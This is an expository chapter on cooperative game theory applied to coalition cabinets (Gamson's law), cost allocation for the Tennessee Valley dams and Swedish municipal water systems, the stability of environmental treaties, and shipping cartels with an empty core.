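The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition partners expect to share the rewards in proportion to the resources they bring. Political scientists use the term *Gamson's law* for the pattern in which a party's share of the ministries matches its share of the government's seats. The bargaining model with random proposers predicts instead that, among three patient and equally powerful parties, the proposer keeps about two thirds of the rewards, however many seats it has.

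The table applies both rules to Kalai's parliament. It gives the share of the ministries that goes to the first party named.

| Government | Gamson's law | First party proposes | Second party proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 38 | 24% | 67% | 33% |
| 12 and 49 | 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 38 and 49 | 44% | 67% | 33% |

Gamson's law would also determine which government forms. The 12-seat party gets a larger share with the 38-seat party than with the 49-seat party, and the 38-seat party gets 76% with the 12-seat party but 44% with the 49-seat party. The two smaller parties are each other's first choice, so they would govern together. The fixed sharing rule therefore turns a game with an empty core into a hedonic game with a stable coalition structure.

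In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found that a party's share of the ministries rose almost one for one with its share of the seats, with a correlation above 0.9. Small parties got slightly more than their proportional share. In 2006 Paul Warwick and James Druckman used a survey of experts to weight the ministries by importance, and found that the shares were still close to proportional.

Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2005. They measured a party's strength by its voting weight, which reflects the majorities it can help form, instead of by its seats. They found that the party leading the negotiations received substantially more than its weight, as bargaining theory predicts.

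The choice of measure explains much of this disagreement. Suppose the parties with 49 and 12 seats govern together and take 80% and 20% of the ministries. This division is proportional to their seats. But the two parties have equal voting weight in this parliament, so the same division looks like a bonus of 30 percentage points for the larger party, which usually leads the negotiations. Governments led by small parties would show whether the larger share comes from having more seats or from leading the negotiations, but they are rare.

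Shares may also be proportional because parties often agree to govern together before an election. Royce Carroll and Gary Cox argued in 2007 that a promise to share ministries in proportion to seats gives each partner a reason to campaign hard, and found that governments based on pre-election pacts follow Gamson's law more closely.

### Shared costs

When towns build a water system together, a coalition's worth is the money it saves. Kalai gives an example with three towns that need water purification plants. Separate plants would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars. The first two towns could build a joint plant for 40 million, the first and third for 60 million, and the second and third for 80 million. One plant for all three also costs 80 million, which saves 20 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays about 26.7 million, and the first town would rather build its own plant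 for 20 million.

Let c(S) be the lowest cost of serving the members of S alone, and y(S) the total they pay in the joint project. The *stand-alone test* requires that y(S) ≤ c(S) for every group S and that the payments add up to c(N), the cost of serving everyone. If an allocation passes, no group can save money by leaving, so the allocations that pass form the core of the cost game.

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, point out that the test is equivalent to requiring every group to pay at least what it adds to the total cost. If a group pays less than that, the others pay more than it would cost to serve them alone. This requirement makes sense even when nobody is free to leave, because it prevents some users from being made to subsidise others.

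### The Tennessee Valley dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American federal agency, built dams that served navigation, flood control and power generation at once. Congress required it to divide the cost among these purposes. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* records seven such divisions, the last of which covers the 16 multipurpose projects in operation in June 1945.

The players in this game are the purposes that the dams served, such as navigation and power. TVA engineers designed three imaginary systems, each serving one purpose as well as the real dams did. For navigation they planned ten dams with locks. For power they took the 856,000 kilowatts that the real system could supply and priced them at $438 each. From the cost of each system they subtracted the *direct costs*, which the real system incurred for that purpose only, such as locks or generators. They then divided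 the joint costs roughly in proportion to what remained.

| Millions of dollars | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a separate system | 225.5 | 227.7 | 374.9 | 828.2 |
| Direct cost in the real system | 41.3 | 47.3 | 128.6 | 217.1 |
| Difference | 184.3 | 180.4 | 246.3 | 611.0 |
| Share of joint costs, after rounding | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Joint costs charged | 103.7 | 103.7 | 138.3 | 345.6 |
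| Total charged | 145.0 | 151.0 | 266.9 | 562.8 |

Each purpose pays much less than a separate system would cost it, so the division passes the stand-alone test for single purposes. The rule for splitting joint costs also matters less than it might seem. If the TVA had split them equally, power's share of the total would have fallen only from 47% to 43%, because the direct costs would not change. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) makes this point about the first three dams.

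To test pairs of purposes, we need the cost of a system that serves each pair. Joseph Ransmeier's 1942 study of the TVA lists these costs for an earlier plan, in millions of dollars.

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

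Navigation must pay at least 412.6 − 367.4 = 45.2, the cost it adds to the other two, and at most 163.5. By the same reasoning, flood control pays between 33.8 and 140.8, and power between 111.0 and 250.1. Any division of the 412.6 within these limits is in the core. One method the TVA considered charges each purpose the cost it adds and divides the rest in proportion to the gap between that amount and the cost of a separate system. It gives 117.5 for navigation, 99.2 for flood control and 196.0 for power.

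Heaney and Straffin (1981), in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, applied the core and the nucleolus to the problem. With Ransmeier's figures, the nucleolus gives (116.2, 93.5, 202.8) and the Shapley value gives (117.8, 100.8, 194.0). Both are within a few percent of the engineers' answer. But an equal split of 137.5 each is in the core too, so the stand-alone test rules out very little here.

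The TVA's method uses only the cost of each purpose alone and the cost of adding it last. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, explain that methods of this kind can give allocations outside the core because they leave out the costs of groups of intermediate size. A project with three purposes has no such groups, since any two purposes are all but one, but a larger project has many.

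### Six groups of towns in Sweden

Young and colleagues tested seven methods on 18 municipalities in Skåne, southern Sweden. Pricing a system for every possible coalition would have taken 262,143 calculations, so they merged the municipalities into six groups that already shared pipes or lay along the same route. They designed a system to meet the water demand that planners had forecast in 1970 for 1980. Separate systems for the six groups would cost 108.6 million kronor, and a joint system would cost 83.8 million.

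The table compares four of the methods, in millions of kronor. The third column shows the *separable costs–remaining benefits* (SCRB) method, a successor to the TVA's methods that is common among water engineers. It caps each player's contribution at the player's benefit if that is lower than the cost of going alone.

| Group | Cost alone | By population | SCRB | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
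| Ängelholm area | 21.95 | 10.13 | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| Helsingborg area | 17.08 | 21.00 | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| Kävlinge and Lomma | 10.91 | 3.19 | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| Lund | 15.88 | 8.22 | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| Malmö area | 20.81 | 34.22 | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| Trelleborg area | 21.98 | 7.07 | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 |
| Helsingborg, Kävlinge–Lomma and Lund together | 27.26 | 32.41 | 29.80 | 27.69 | 25.67 |

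Charging by population would make the Malmö area pay 34.2 million for water that it could supply alone for 20.8 million. Malmö and Helsingborg have many inhabitants, but they also own the existing pipelines and are close to the lakes. The remote areas of Ängelholm and Trelleborg are costly to serve and would pay less than they add to the total cost.

The SCRB method and the Shapley value pass the first check because neither charges any single group more than it would pay alone. But the last row shows that both overcharge three neighbours, Helsingborg, Kävlinge–Lomma and Lund, which could serve themselves together for 27.26 million. The SCRB method charges them 29.80 million and the Shapley value 27.69 million. The nucleolus charges no combination of groups more than it would pay on its own, because the core of this game is not empty.

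The nucleolus has a different flaw. If the joint project ran 4 million over budget, Kävlinge and Lomma would pay less than before, as they would under the SCRB method. This matters because partners usually agree on a method before anyone knows the final cost. Young and colleagues prefer a variant, the *proportional nucleolus*, which passes the stand-alone test whenever possible and divides an overrun in proportion to what each partner saves.

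Practice has not followed the theory closely. The company that planned the region's real project, with an 80-kilometre tunnel from a distant lake, charged its members by population. In 1954 the US Army, the Interior Department and the Federal Power Commission accepted three methods for multipurpose dams, including the TVA's method and SCRB, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* (1999). Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, wrote that theory was still far ahead of practice and needed to become simpler. Charging by population requires only one number from each town, which towns can hardly dispute, while finding the core requires an estimate for every coalition.

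### Treaties

In the ten-country treaty game, the largest stable treaty had three members. Real treaties are much larger.

| Treaty | Members | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on the ozone layer | 198 | Phase out listed chemicals on a fixed timetable |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997), on climate | 192 | Meet emission limits, for industrialised countries only |
| Paris Agreement (2015), on climate | 194 after the American withdrawal in January 2026 | Submit a pledge of their own choosing every five years |

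Membership alone does not refute the theory, which is about effort rather than signatures. Suppose a treaty requires the same effort q from all ten countries in the earlier game. Each gets 10q − q²/2. A country that quits makes its usual effort of 1 and, if the others carry on as before, gets 9q + ½, so quitting raises its payoff by (q − 1)²/2.

| Effort asked of each country | Payoff of each member | Gain from quitting |
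|---|---|---|
| 1 (no more than without a treaty) | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 8 |
| 10 (best for the group) | 50 | 40.5 |

Strictly, all ten stay only if the treaty requires nothing new. But a treaty that requires an effort of 2 almost doubles everyone's payoff, and the gain from quitting is so small that concern for reputation might outweigh it. Broad treaties may require little to keep members from quitting. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may show only that governments agree to what they would have done anyway.

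The climate treaties fit this pattern. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits. The United States never ratified it, Canada left in 2012, and the countries that accepted limits for the second period produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. The Paris Agreement lets each government write its own pledge, and nearly every government joined. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, which is above the agreement's goal of staying below 2°C.

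The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside it. The same month, its government announced that it would also leave the 1992 United Nations climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement is based. No other country left the agreement with it. This fits the delta assumption, under which the remaining members stay together, better than the gamma assumption, under which they disband. But it is weak evidence, because members choose their own pledges and so give up little by staying.

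The Montreal Protocol does require a lot of its members, and countries have largely eliminated the chemicals it covers. Its members had stronger reasons to act than members of a climate treaty do. The American government estimated in the 1980s that cutting these chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country followed. In the treaty game, this means the effort a country would choose alone was already high. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts were largely voluntary in this sense.

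The treaty also required members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out became less attractive with every country that joined. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. From 1990 a fund covered poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Economists disagree about how much the trade ban achieved, because nobody can observe how many countries would have joined without it.

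In the treaty game, a trade penalty on outsiders works by cancelling the gain from quitting. A penalty that lowers the quitter's payoff by 2 would sustain an effort of 3 in the table, and a penalty of 8 would sustain an effort of 5. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club* whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no ambitious climate coalition is stable without penalties, but tariffs of a few percent bring in most regions at a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $100 per ton, few regions join even with a 10% tariff.

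The European Union's carbon border charge, which entered its full phase in January 2026, is much narrower than a uniform tariff because it applies only to the carbon in certain goods, such as steel and cement. Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to be too small to persuade countries to join. His model of a uniform tariff assumes that non-members do not retaliate, but a large country might well do so. The club would then have to predict how outsiders would react to its own response.

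### Cartels and the empty core

As in the Cournot market, a cartel member that dislikes its quota can leave and sell at the high price the others maintain. Angola left the oil producers' organisation OPEC in 2024 after a dispute over its quota. Qatar and Ecuador had left earlier for other reasons.

Beginning in the 1970s, the economist Lester Telser made a different argument about cartels. In some industries, he argued, competition among sellers and buyers has no stable outcome because the core is empty. This can happen when producers cannot adjust capacity in small steps and must pay a large cost whenever they operate at all.

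Suppose a sailing costs 100, full or not, and a ship holds two loads. Two rival shipowners serve three exporters, who would each pay up to 80 to send one load. A full ship earns a surplus of 160 − 100 = 60, and a ship with one load loses money, so the best plan is one sailing that leaves out one exporter. Either owner and any two exporters can earn the whole 60 together. Nobody belongs to every such coalition, so the core is empty, as in the majority game.

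The freight rate never settles. If two exporters pay 50 each, the third can offer 60 for a place, and the exporter who loses that place can make the idle shipowner an offer. If the two owners merge or agree to act as one, no coalition can earn anything without them. The core then contains exactly one outcome, in which the exporters pay 80 each and the owners keep all 60. The cartel creates stability in the same way as player A in the altered majority game, who must belong to every winning pair.

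In 1989 William Sjostrom applied the argument to *shipping conferences*, groups of lines that agreed on freight rates and schedules for a route and often gave rebates to exporters who used only conference ships. The usual explanation is that conferences raised prices. Sjostrom argued that they kept regular services running in a market that would otherwise have no equilibrium, and that a loyalty rebate acts as a cost of leaving, like the ε in the ε-core. Sjostrom compared conferences across routes to see which explanation better predicted where strong agreements appeared, and found more support for the empty core. Craig Pirrong reached a similar conclusion in 1992 about liner shipping, as opposed to ships that carry bulk cargo for a single customer.

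George Bittlingmayer had applied the same reasoning in 1982 to American makers of iron pipe, who ran a cartel in the 1890s. After the courts struck it down, several of the firms merged. By this argument, they would have had less need to merge if competition had been workable.

Critics reply that the problem shrinks as the number of exporters grows. Three exporters would need 30 each to be content, or 90 in total, but only 60 is available. With 101 exporters and enough ships, 50 full sailings earn 3,000, and the exporters would need 3,030. A leaving cost of about 1% is then enough to make some division stable, so the core is nearly non-empty in a large market. Advance contracts can also hold exporters to a ship without any agreement among the shipping lines. The law professor John Wiley argued in 1987 that core theory gives courts no good reason to relax the law against cartels.

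The conferences also behaved in ways that fit the older explanation. Fiona Scott Morton studied entry into British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929 and found that they sometimes started price wars against newcomers, usually those with weaker finances. Driving out a rival is hard to describe as stabilizing an agreement among the remaining firms, although defenders of the empty-core explanation can answer that the entrant is what makes the core empty.

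The European Union provided a rough test in 2008, when it ended the conferences' exemption from competition law after its officials concluded that liner services did not need it. Regular services continued, which counts against the strongest form of the argument. But rates swung sharply in the following years, the Korean line Hanjin went bankrupt in 2016, and the surviving companies merged or shared ships in alliances. This record fits both explanations, since companies would consolidate if the industry had an empty core, and also if they wanted to recover their market power.

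### What the record cannot settle

Both explanations of shipping conferences, like most of the evidence above, depend on what coalitions would have earned if they had formed, which nobody can observe.

The TVA shows how uncertain such figures are even when engineers take great care. The upper limit on navigation's share of the costs was based on dams that were never built, and estimates of navigation's benefit varied widely. In 1926 the Army's engineers expected traffic on the river to save 22.8 million dollars a year in transport costs by 1940. A later TVA survey of 3,700 likely shippers produced an estimate of 3.5 million, and in 1948 the Army's engineers expected 8.1 million once traffic had matured. A division of costs that caps each purpose's payment at its benefit could therefore vary greatly with the year of the forecast.

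Analysts also partly choose who the players are. Young and colleagues note that dividing the cost directly among the individual Swedish municipalities might give different bills from dividing it first among six groups and then within each group. They also had to decide which pipes and pumps a town would need in any case, because some methods give different answers when the game includes these costs.

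The worth of each coalition is clearer in a parliament, but researchers can misjudge how far seat counts determine the outcome. In data published with *The Basic Arithmetic of Legislative Decisions* (2014), many postwar European parliaments were so close to the boundary between two types that a slightly different election result would have changed their type and probably led to a different kind of government. In Kalai's parliament, one more vote would give the largest party its own majority, and the core would no longer be empty. Seat counts also leave out what parties think of one another, and datasets record only the coalition that took office, not the alternatives or the offers that party leaders refused in private.

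Researchers can assume that the coalitions they observe are stable and infer which coalition worths would make them so. This gives useful estimates of what towns gain from a merger or what parties want from a government, but it cannot test whether the coalitions are stable, because the estimates assume that they are. Defending a cartel on the grounds that its industry has an empty core is circular in the same way if the only evidence of the empty core is that the firms colluded. An independent measure of costs and demand would avoid this problem, but for most industries that measure has to come from the firms themselves.
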